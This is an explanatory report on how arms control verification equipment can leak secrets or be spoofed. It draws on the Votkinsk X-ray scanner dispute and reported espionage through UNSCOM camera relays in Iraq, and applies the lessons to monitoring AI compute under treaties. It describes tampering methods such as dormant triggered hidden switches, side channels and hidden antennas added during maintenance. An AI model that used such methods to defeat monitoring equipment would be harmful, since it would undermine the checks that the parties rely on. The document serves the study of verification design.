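# Security of verification equipment in arms control and its lessons for monitoring AI treaties

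## What verification equipment must do for two parties that distrust each other

Arms control verification means checking whether a state keeps its promises about weapons or nuclear material. Some of it happens at a distance, through satellites and other means of intelligence. The rest needs equipment on the ground, such as scanners, radiation detectors, cameras and seals. Most of that equipment stands on the territory of one party so that another, which distrusts it, can check its compliance. Both therefore have reason to worry about what is inside the equipment.

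The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental body founded in 1957, has the longest experience with such equipment. Its safeguards are measures to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it has and where. IAEA inspectors then compare the declaration with their own samples and measurements, and with what their seals and cameras recorded between visits.

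US-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s relied only on satellites and similar means for verification, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and let each send inspectors to the other's missile bases and elimination sites. Permanent monitoring of missile factories also began in these years. Foreign equipment now had to operate for years near things its hosts wanted to keep secret.

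### A detector and a warhead

Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. It brings out a closed container and declares that there is a warhead inside. The other state sends a team with a radiation detector to check. The party whose site, weapon or computer is under examination is the host, and the party or agency that does the checking is the inspector. (Much of the technical literature calls the inspector the "monitoring party".)

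Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away. If the container held nuclear waste or spent reactor fuel, the two parties could read the instrument together. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out that such measurements are routine in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. If the container holds a warhead, the instrument may be the same, but the host cannot share the reading.

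The reason is that the reading contains too much information. In a complete warhead, other materials surround the plutonium or uranium, absorbing some of the radiation and distorting the rest in a pattern that can reveal how the weapon is built. According to Mayhew and colleagues, enough shielding can also help a host cheat, because the inspector may not be able to tell a real warhead from another radioactive object put in its place. Showing the inspector the whole reading would therefore reveal the design, but showing only a green light would require the inspector to trust whoever built the light.

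Verification equipment can fail through leakage or spoofing. Leakage, which harms the host, is the escape of information through a device beyond what the parties agreed it may report. Spoofing, which harms the inspector, is making a device, seal or data stream falsely show compliance. Protecting against one tends to make the other easier. The usual proposal for warheads is an information barrier, a system of hardware and software that measures a secret object and releases only an agreed result, usually pass or fail. MacArthur and colleagues remark that a barrier that does this well also keeps the inspector from seeing anything that could confirm the host's declaration. Setting the range of readings that count as a pass involves the same tradeoff, because a narrow range reveals something about the weapon and a wide one makes the test easier to fool.

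Each party therefore wants its own assurance before it will accept the device. Certification is the host's process for confirming that the device will not reveal secrets or cause harm, which matters because the device may operate next to a nuclear weapon. Authentication is the inspector's process for confirming that the device reports true measurements. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, summarised the two needs. The inspector needs to know that the displayed results are authentic, and the host needs to know that the device does not accidentally disclose sensitive information. Both processes are narrower than equipment approval, which covers all the testing and authorisation a device must pass before anyone may use it in the field.

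### Who had the device last

Neither assurance is especially hard to get on its own, but it is hard to get both from the same machine. An inspector who builds a detector at home, carries it to the site, uses it and carries it back can trust the result completely. The host can be equally sure that no information has leaked if it builds the detector itself and always keeps possession of it.

Whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. If that was the inspector, it could have added a recorder or a small transmitter, and the host's certification may no longer be valid. If it was the host, it could have added a hidden switch, a concealed feature that lets one party change a device's result during an inspection, and the inspector's authentication may no longer be valid. Both parties will therefore insist on the last private examination, but only one can have it. Examining the device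 together helps somewhat, but each side would have to show the other what it looks for, which it may well want to keep secret.

The inspector would most like to take home the detector that was used and pull it apart, but the host is unlikely to allow this because that detector has measured a warhead. Designers try to ensure that such a system holds nothing secret once the power is off, and MacArthur and colleagues include this among their design rules. If the rule were not met perfectly, though, handing over the detector could reveal the host's weapon design to a rival.

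Testing the equipment on site doesn't solve the problem either. The obvious test is to put a known radioactive source in front of the detector and check whether the detector gives the right result. For a warhead detector, the source would have to be several kilograms of plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, which belongs to the host and is kept in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could place such a source in the machine without the host knowing which source it is. They suggest a generator of artificial pulses as a partial substitute, which would test everything except the detectors.

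A correct answer in a test would not prove much. Geelhood (2001), in guidelines on designing equipment for authentication, describes a hidden feature that stays dormant until an outside signal triggers it, then changes how the equipment responds to the object being measured. Ordinary functional tests would miss it unless someone could compel the host to send the signal during the test. Geelhood concludes that authentication requires complete openness in all the hardware and software. This openness need not conflict with secrecy, because the inspector may know everything about the machine and still learn nothing about the particular warhead, provided that the machine is simple enough to understand fully.

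MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure to avoid the problem of last access. The two parties design the machine together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where its engineers may do what they like to it. Any others are stored under joint seal as spares. The parties then test the chosen machine together and use it. The host is the last party to have private access to the machine that measures the warhead, since the inspector takes home a different copy.

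To illustrate the protection the lottery gives, suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three home to a laboratory that never misses an alteration. A host that doctors two of the ten has about a 13% chance of success, meaning that one doctored copy goes into use and the other stays out of the laboratory. It has a 53% chance of getting caught. Doctoring more copies does not help, because the chance of getting caught rises faster than the chance that a doctored copy goes into use. These are poor odds for a government that exposure would badly hurt.

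But the arithmetic holds only if the laboratory can find any alteration, which is difficult with a modern chip, and if nobody swaps or changes the chosen copy between the draw and the measurement. The inspector therefore has to keep control of a machine inside somebody else's building. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood", although people often invoke it.

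They also leave out the case in which one party is not committed to the agreement. That may be reasonable for starting a design process, since two hostile engineering teams would never finish one, but it is an odd omission in a scheme meant to detect cheating. They argue that the parties have incentives to behave because, under most treaties, the host of one inspection will later be the inspector, and because either side can veto a design that does not satisfy it. The first incentive is weaker where inspections run only one way, as when the IAEA inspects a state that has no right to inspect anybody in return.

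It also matters who builds the equipment. In most IAEA safeguards work, the inspector designs, builds and authenticates the instruments, and the host then gets an opportunity to certify them. For some warhead-material detectors, the host has instead built and certified the system, and the inspector has then had an opportunity to authenticate it, which MacArthur and colleagues describe as "often very constrained". The side that goes second has the harder job. Under IAEA safeguards, the secrets at risk are mostly commercial ones about how a plant works, whereas a warhead detector could reveal a weapon design.

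### Four points of attack

An adversary has four main opportunities to get at a piece of verification equipment, and they follow the course of its life.

The earliest opportunity to compromise verification equipment is during design and manufacture, when a party that draws a circuit, writes the software or makes a chip can add something the other party does not know about. MacArthur and colleagues would forbid both sides from using any "black box", meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that the other side does not fully understand. They recommend equipment with few functions, simple links between modules, and documentation good enough for an outsider to build a copy. Such a rule can bind the two parties to an agreement, but it is less effective for components that a commercial supplier made years earlier for another purpose, without either party watching.

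During delivery and storage, equipment travels in crates, waits in customs sheds and spends most of its time in a locked room between visits. The host is in the stronger position at this stage because the room is in its own building, so it mainly needs to worry about what happened before the crate arrived. The inspector has to leave the equipment for months with the people it suspects. It relies on seals and other tamper-indicating devices, which do not stop anyone from getting in but are meant to show that someone did.

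While the device is in use, the host can try to deceive it without touching it, by presenting a false object, adding shielding or sending the signal that triggers a hidden switch. The inspector can try to extract information from the device's emissions. Electronics give off radio waves, heat, light and sound as they work, and any of these can become a side channel, an unintended path through which information leaks. An information barrier that displays only a green light would still fail if someone nearby could work out the measurement from its radio noise. The same Los Alamos list therefore includes a rule that equipment should suppress stray radio, infrared, ultraviolet and acoustic signals.

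Finally, the data need protection after they are collected. While a camera's pictures or a detector's results are on their way from the site to whoever will judge them, the host might replace today's recording with last month's. Inspectors therefore use authentication hardware and software to confirm where the data came from and that nobody has changed them. The risk of a leak lasts much longer. Once an inspecting body holds pictures of a factory floor or a list of sites, the safety of the host's secrets depends on that body's computers and staff, however secure the camera was. A military planner could also use the list of sites to choose targets.

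Some attacks fall into more than one of these categories. A trojan inserted into a chip at the factory may do nothing until an inspection ten years later. It still matters where an attack got in, because different entry points need different remedies, and even a good seal won't help if the chip was compromised at the factory.

### The treaties as they stand

Field experience with verification equipment comes mainly from scanners, cameras and seals, while knowledge of warhead detectors comes from laboratories and exercises. The US–Russian treaties counted missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads mostly through agreed counting rules, so inspectors never needed a machine to check whether an object was a real warhead. Researchers have worked on such machines for decades, and Mayhew and colleagues describe some as fairly mature, but no treaty has yet used one. In the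 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA made a serious attempt with the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to put surplus weapons material under IAEA verification. It ended in 2002 after losing political momentum, and questions about how to authenticate the equipment were still unresolved.

The United States and Russia currently have no arms control treaty under which to gain more verification experience. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for on-site inspections, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The Russian newspaper Kommersant noted in *Садитесь, тройка!* that this left the two countries, for the first time since the 1970s, with no formal arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks about a new treaty.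 Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they do not limit arsenals.

Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Trump refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new kind of agreement that would include China. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals. The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say a formal dialogue was beginning, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, Kommersant's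 *Рябков* (2026) reported.

New arms control agreements with independent verification became rare long before this year's diplomacy. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. The paper came out of a two-day research sprint, and its categories look rough. It lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, though neither provided for any inspectors. The drop after the 1990s is too steep for that to matter much. Most of the people who have installed a scanner at a rival's missile plant, or argued with its engineers about what the scanner could see, did so a generation ago.

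AI compute is now part of this discussion because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, physical objects that inspectors could in principle count and locate, as earlier inspectors counted missiles. Compute monitoring means checking how many AI chips a party has, where they are and what they are used for. It would put one party's equipment inside or beside another's data centres, where the equipment could leak commercial and military secrets or falsely report compliance.

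## The X-ray scanner dispute at Votkinsk, 1988–1990

In March 1990 three missiles left the Votkinsk factory in the Ural Mountains without passing through the American X-ray machine at its gate. Soviet officials did not accept that the machine was ready, while American officials held that the INF Treaty gave them the right to use it. The dispute took about a month to settle and was largely about information leakage. The Soviet Union had agreed to let the machine measure a missile but feared that it would reveal more than the agreed measurements.

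The fullest account is Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), which the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency published as a history of its own work. The Federation of American Scientists also has the chapter on the factory online, under the title *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

### Two missiles that looked alike

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant was in a closed city of 100,000 people. It had assembled three of the missile types that the treaty banned, including the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile with three warheads. It continued to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. Soviet negotiators described the SS-25 as "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20.

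The similarity worried Washington, because SS-20s might keep leaving the plant disguised as SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in closed canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. According to Harahan, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so an inspector who could not open the canister had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside it.

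The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live at the plant and watch its exits day and night for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. In Geneva, Soviet negotiators proposed giving the inspectors sensors and "nondamaging" imaging devices to examine departing railcars. The treaty also let the inspectors choose a missile eight times a year and look at it with the canister open.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) said it was unclear why anyone would hide an SS-20 inside the shell of a more capable missile. But the treaty banned the whole class, so even one surviving SS-20 would have violated it. The United States said it would not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until it had the scanner.

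### What CargoScan could show

The scanner's commercial name was CargoScan. If Soviet officials declared that a missile exceeded a certain length, and American inspectors confirmed it, the inspectors attached the missile's railcar to a cable that pulled it through a shielded building. There a particle accelerator produced X-rays of 9 million electron volts, far more energetic than those used in ordinary medical imaging. These X-rays could pass through the canister and missile to form an image, which the inspectors would use to measure the length and diameter of the second stage.

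The inspectors were not entitled to much else. The Los Angeles Times reported that the machine could view only a "slice" of the missile. But depending on its power and scope, it could have picked up details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its fuel grains, the shaped blocks of solid propellant inside. To find the end of the stage, the beam had to pass through the part that the host wanted to keep secret. CargoScan also gave the inspectors an image, whereas an information barrier would have given them only a pass or a fail. Protecting the host's secrets therefore depended heavily on how the inspectors ran the machine and what they did with the recordings.

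The Soviet side examined the scanner at length before accepting it. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation went to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to look at a full-scale model. Soviet officials later insisted on extensive test results and other documents. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials privately called these requests reasonable and saw them as a way to ensure that the machine would not collect more than the treaty permitted. Certification was still far from over in June 1989. According to Harahan, Soviet officials had yet to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test the machine. Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures.

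The scanner was already late by then. Senator Jesse Helms, an outspoken opponent of arms agreements with Moscow, complained that it should have reached Votkinsk in December 1988. The American side caused much of the delay, because the machine had not existed before the treaty and took longer to build than expected. Some officials thought the American approach was technological "overkill". The Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared system that measured passing vehicles and sent the results to a computer. Soviet inspectors monitoring a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, had four cameras and a long pole with black and white stripes.

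The Soviet Union also had the right to install an X-ray machine at Magna but chose not to, so the United States was asking for an intrusion that it did not have to accept at its own plant. MacArthur and colleagues' argument that parties behave well because each host will later be an inspector therefore had little force here.

On 21 December 1989 the American ambassador Steven Steiner and the Soviet ambassador Mikhail Strel'tsov signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which set detailed rules for exercising the treaty's broad rights. Harahan says it covered the requirements for CargoScan and the procedures for installing it. It also made clear that the inspector could install agreed equipment after the treaty's first six months, so the United States kept its right to a scanner even though the scanner arrived late.

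Under the memorandum, hosts could keep equipment that inspectors brought into the country from reaching the site. If the host's escorts concluded that an item could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty", the inspectors could argue for it. If the escorts remained unconvinced, the item did not go to the site, and both team leaders sent their views in writing to their governments. This rule applied to equipment on arrival, so it did not settle what would happen if the host objected to a machine already at the factory gate.

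### The railcar in the shed

The Americans installed the X-ray unit in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about data storage on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection. He maintained that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised him to use the scanner, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

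On 1 March the Soviet side announced that a railcar with a missile was leaving. Peterson's inspectors measured the car by hand, concluded that it did hold a missile, and asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused to move the car into the scanner building. By agreement, it went instead to a nearby inspection building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked.

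It stayed there for more than a week. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, described the wait in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). Newspaper columnists in Washington had claimed that Soviet guards drew pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander remembered two soldiers with Kalashnikovs, which they never pointed at anyone and sometimes put on the floor while people threw a foam football around.

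On the evening of 9 March, Soviet plant officials announced that the car would leave at once and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked the officials to open the canister, which they did. The car then left, and two more cars with missiles left later that day after inspectors measured them by hand.

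Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* called this probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, though it arose from a narrow technical dispute. The article suggested that Baker was also trying to deny conservative critics an argument against the larger arms treaties that both governments hoped to sign that year. News had emerged the previous week of undeclared Soviet-made SS-23s, another banned missile type, in East Germany.

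The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look led the Americans. He represented the Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, the body in Geneva where the two sides settled treaty disputes. Lev Kokurin of the defence industry led the Soviets. The two delegations spent five days going over the scanner and its procedures with the people who worked at the site, and agreed on what Harahan calls "technical and operational steps" to meet the Soviet concerns. The inspectors were scanning railcars by the end of March, about 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

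The accounts disagree on several details. Harahan and The Moscow Times put the first departure on Friday 9 March, whereas the Los Angeles Times reported that all three canisters left on the Saturday. The Los Angeles Times also wrote that the Soviet side had held one canister for "at least a day", when it had been there since 1 March. It dated the memorandum to more than a year earlier, but the parties had signed it less than three months before, so the Soviet objections were much more recent than the newspaper made them seem.

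Peterson and Lifflander differ more seriously over what to call the incident. Peterson called it a denial of rights. Lifflander wrote that the Americans declared it an "ambiguity" and not a violation. Three years later, in a report to Congress, the White House listed it among Soviet violations of the treaty. The same entry recorded that the Soviet side had objected to American procedures and that the United States had then modified them. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) excerpted and criticised the White House report.

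Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the early 1990s, considered none of the six listed violations militarily significant and attributed most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. The scanner dispute seems better described as an ambiguity than a violation. The treaty gave the United States a right to scan, but the parties had not agreed that the scanner was ready, and American officials had long accepted that the host should have some say in whether it was.

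### Secrecy or stalling

The Soviet officials may have been protecting the missile's design or using secrecy as an excuse to delay inspection. All of these accounts are by Americans, so their descriptions of Soviet motives are secondhand.

The timing is the best evidence for stalling. The Soviet side had seen the model, received documents, signed an agreement that dealt with the scanner and let the Americans install it. It raised the February objections only when scanning was about to start. Peterson had reason to think the parties had already settled these matters. Another possible explanation is that questions about tapes and joint operation become much more pressing once there is a working machine and a real missile waiting to go through it.

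The Soviet Union seems to have had little to gain by stalling. If the railcar had contained an SS-20, opening the canister would have exposed it. Lifflander and his colleagues shone their flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The United States could also check by satellite. Six times in the treaty's first year, at American request, the Soviet side had rolled out all the SS-25s at a base and opened the garage roofs for photographs from space.

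The delay was also costing the factory money, because its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fined it for late deliveries. Plant officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay. Holding up the scanner cost the plant little while missiles could leave after being measured by hand, but from 1 March a finished missile was sitting in a shed. The fines may explain the decision to send it off on 9 March better than any worry about secrets.

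The Soviet objections look sincere. The Americans could take a magnetic tape recording back to the United States, where specialists could study it for much longer than an inspector could at the gate. The missile was full of solid fuel, and Lifflander recalled that the Soviet side worried about what the X-ray beam might do to it. The strongest evidence is that Soviet officials were willing to show the Americans the outside of the missile but not to let them record its inside, as a host would if it was worried about its motor design and had no banned missile to hide.

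The settlement also fits this reading. The United States changed its procedures, and scanning began within weeks. The Soviet concerns were specific enough for engineers to deal with in five days, and according to Harahan, the changes did not prevent CargoScan from doing what the memorandum allowed.

### Inspecting without the scanner

The treaty continued to work throughout the dispute because the inspectors did not depend on the scanner alone. They had monitored Votkinsk for more than a year and a half without it. They watched the exits, patrolled the fence and measured vehicles large enough to hold a missile. When a missile came out, they climbed into the railcar and measured the canister's length and diameter. From this they could tell that a missile was probably inside, but not which one, because the canisters were too similar.

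Opening the canister could settle that. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, who headed the On-Site Inspection Agency, described an earlier inspection at the Kapustin Yar test site, where his team identified an SS-20 after Soviet personnel opened both ends of its canister. At Votkinsk the inspectors could choose which missiles to open, and plant staff could not know their choice in advance.

But the Americans could choose only eight canisters a year to open. If, for illustration, 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. The openings were therefore a reasonable deterrent to large-scale cheating but a weak one to a single violation. Scanning every missile would have been much more likely to catch a single violation. On 9 March the Americans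 looked inside one canister, and the other two missiles left after only being measured by hand.

Whether eight openings were enough depends on what verification is for. Paul Nitze, a former US arms negotiator quoted by Hafemeister, wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. The openings came much closer to meeting that standard than to proving that no SS-20 ever left the plant.

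The parties used the same fallback for radiation detectors. Inspectors at missile sites compared the radiation from a canister with a reference reading they had taken earlier. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Inspectors could therefore look directly at the missile before a doubtful reading became a dispute about the detector.

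This solution was possible because a brief look at a missile's casing revealed less than an X-ray of its motor. A host could not open a warhead for inspectors in the same way without exposing its design.

The factory monitoring rules for START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied on simpler equipment. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists cameras, infrared beams, weight sensors and measuring rods, but no X-ray imager, although the parties could agree to add other equipment. START limited the number of missiles, so its inspectors had less need to tell a banned type from a permitted one inside a closed canister, and the omission may have had little to do with the Votkinsk dispute. The parties had to agree on the fixed field of view of the cameras at the factory gate. Soviet monitors could send their data out by telephone line or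 satellite only unencrypted, so the American host could read it.

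## Espionage through the UN monitoring cameras in Iraq, 1993–1998

At Votkinsk, the government that built the scanner also operated it. In Iraq in the 1990s, the inspector was a United Nations body that depended on governments for much of its staff and equipment. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence agencies had exploited this dependence by hiding antennas in the radio stations that relayed pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras and using them to listen to the Iraqi army. If the report is true, the supplier of the equipment deceived both the host and the inspector.

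### Cameras in Iraqi factories

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 under resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. It also had to monitor Iraqi industry to prevent Iraq from acquiring such weapons again. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, with UNSCOM's help.

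After losing a war, Iraq accepted terms that let UNSCOM's inspectors go anywhere without notice and install remote monitoring equipment. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, called these the most intrusive international inspections ever carried out. Governments lent UNSCOM the inspectors, often from defence laboratories, and UNSCOM told its inspectors not to take instructions from any government while they served. By October 1996 UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million in cash. The United Nations (1996) valued the aircraft, equipment and experts that governments had provided at about twice that.

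In April 1993 UNSCOM asked the US State Department for equipment to watch two rocket-motor test stands in Iraq. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, delivered two video systems within two weeks. By June 1994 it had a second design in service, which extended monitoring to 25 facilities. The laboratory's paper, *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996), explains that diplomatic deadlines left no time to consider a wide range of international suppliers. At least at the start, therefore, UNSCOM's dependence on American hardware had an innocent explanation.

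At first the cameras recorded onto magnetic tape at each site, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. According to Barton Gellman of the Washington Post (1999), UNSCOM began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio in March 1996, with Iraq's consent. Relays called repeater stations received and boosted the signal along the way. Inspectors could now watch a distant factory almost in real time.

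UNSCOM's own reports suggest a more gradual change. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) states that staff in Baghdad could already view the cameras at missile sites remotely, though they still collected tapes every 30 days. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (April 1996) describes the repeater system as "recently completed". Some radio links must therefore have existed before the repeaters were finished.

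The cameras were useful. In April 1995 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to stop using machinery that it had bought for a banned rocket-engine programme and now had to destroy. Factory staff kept making missile parts on it, which UNSCOM discovered mainly through the cameras. Iraq destroyed the machinery by the end of July. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a paper from Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, warned that cameras could not replace trained inspectors on site but recommended similar systems for building confidence between states elsewhere.

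Published counts of monitored sites range from three to several hundred because they cover different things. Gellman wrote that the remote monitoring system covered more than 300 installations. UNSCOM reported over 40 cameras at 16 missile sites in 1995, and about ten cameras at three biological sites in October 1996. The Iraqi government, in *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, counted 130 cameras at 29 sites in all fields, including nuclear, although its breakdown adds to only 26 sites. It also counted 595 sites under the whole monitoring plan by the end of 1998, most of which inspectors visited but did not film. A CIA report described in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* counted 30 cameras at seven sites, but covered only suspected chemical and biological weapons production.

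Gellman's figure probably includes all monitored sites, with or without cameras. In October 1996, for example, UNSCOM was monitoring 86 biological sites and had cameras at three of them. Probably no more than a few dozen sites had cameras.

### Antennas in the relay stations

According to Gellman, the American technicians who installed and maintained the radio system were intelligence operatives. They built repeater stations with hidden antennas that could intercept microwave transmissions, and placed some of the stations near important junctions in the Iraqi military's communications network.

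Iraqi commanders sent orders to infantry and armoured units over microwave links, using a chain of towers that each sent a narrow beam to the next, typically from one hilltop to another. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting such a beam, but a receiver on the ground in the right place can do it. UNSCOM's relay system gave American intelligence a reason to put radio equipment in such places and to keep sending people to maintain it.

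The system's main designer was a military intelligence operative, according to Gellman. He and his team made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. They told UNSCOM so little about their work that its director of operations, US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed with the designer several times. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two other technicians lent by the United States to run the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

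American officials told Gellman they had not wanted their access to Iraqi communications to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They therefore did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the operation. Gellman's sources said the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

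The intercepted traffic was of little use to UNSCOM. One inspector said the commission had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

The officials had considered the damage that exposure would do to international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely. They seem to have underestimated the risk of discovery. UNSCOM's own technical staff noticed bursts of radio transmission from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted his message to Tehran and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency about it. Gellman's sources said the agency gave no explanation.

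### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about

A separate American operation, code-named Shake the Tree, used commercial scanners to pick up the low-powered radios that Iraqi security services used to direct the hiding of weapons and documents. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and had asked for American help.

Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed spies among UNSCOM's staff in Baghdad. After 1992, Tucker wrote, surprise inspections repeatedly found nothing, and several sites looked as if they had been cleaned out in advance. When a senior Iraqi defector met UNSCOM's chairman, Ekeus, in Jordan in 1995, he recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents.

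The Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the scanner operation in January 1999, and the Clinton administration confirmed it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the United States gave Butler and Duelfer the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The United States reportedly used some of what it learned to help choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. Administration officials replied that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. They also blamed Iraq for using the same services to protect its illicit weapons and its leaders.

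The scanner operation thus also went beyond disarmament, but it had begun as help to the inspector. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the antenna operation differed because UNSCOM did not know about it and the information had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate.

### How good the evidence is

Gellman's account of the antennas relies on anonymous US government employees and on documents that his article does not quote. Ekeus told him, "I think it can't be true." The repeater stations stood in the open under Iraqi control, and Iraqi counterintelligence agents constantly took them apart. Ekeus thought the agents would have noticed any part that did not belong in a video relay.

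This is a serious objection, and the Iraqi government's complaints offer only a partial answer to it. In *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, the government said that its officials could not open UNSCOM's equipment cases on arrival because UNSCOM staff had legal immunity. But immunity would not have stopped technicians from examining a repeater station later, once it was on a hillside. They may have looked and missed the antennas, since a repeater station is full of radio equipment. Iraq accused UNSCOM of keeping listening devices in UNSCOM's Baghdad centre and vehicles, but its published complaints do not mention any in the repeater stations, although it would have had good reason to publicise any that its agents found there.

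The US government's response makes Gellman's account more believable. In January 1999 a senior American official told reporters that the United States did not put its agents on UN teams. On 23 February a State Department spokesman dismissed the spying charges as useful only to Saddam Hussein's propaganda. But when Gellman put his findings to the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, none would repeat a categorical denial. The government also asked him to withhold the names of the three technicians, which it would have had little reason to do if they were ordinary camera engineers.

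The White House did not confirm the story. A spokesman, David Leavy, said on the day of publication that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover Iraq's weapons. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. He denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government.

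The account is probably right in outline. Ekeus and Butler were in the best position among UN officials to know about such an operation, but they were also the people it was meant to deceive. Butler reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

### Why checking the cameras would not have helped

The cameras seem to have worked as intended. According to Gellman, the leak came from the people authorized to install and service the system. The hidden antennas could operate without altering the pictures or even using them.

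Authentication, the inspector's check that a device reports true measurements, would therefore not have exposed the spying. UNSCOM could have confirmed that every picture was genuine without learning what else the stations were doing. Restricting the output would not have helped either, because the stations would have needed the same masts and maintenance visits even if the cameras had shown only a green light.

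Certification, the host's check that a device does not leak secrets, might have caught the antennas, but Iraq was in a weak position to carry it out. Escorts under the INF Treaty could hold back suspicious equipment on arrival, whereas Iraq claimed that it could not look inside the boxes. Iraq did have access to the stations after they were installed, which makes Ekeus's doubts credible.

UNSCOM could have examined the stations too, but it would have needed engineers who did not work for the supplier, and it would have had to repeat the examination. An inspection on the day of installation proves little if the supplier's technicians come back the next month with tools and spare parts. MacArthur and colleagues' lottery among identical copies has the same weakness, because it gives little assurance about a machine that somebody services afterwards. Maintenance gives a supplier many opportunities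 to tamper, although one is enough if it alters a chip at the factory.

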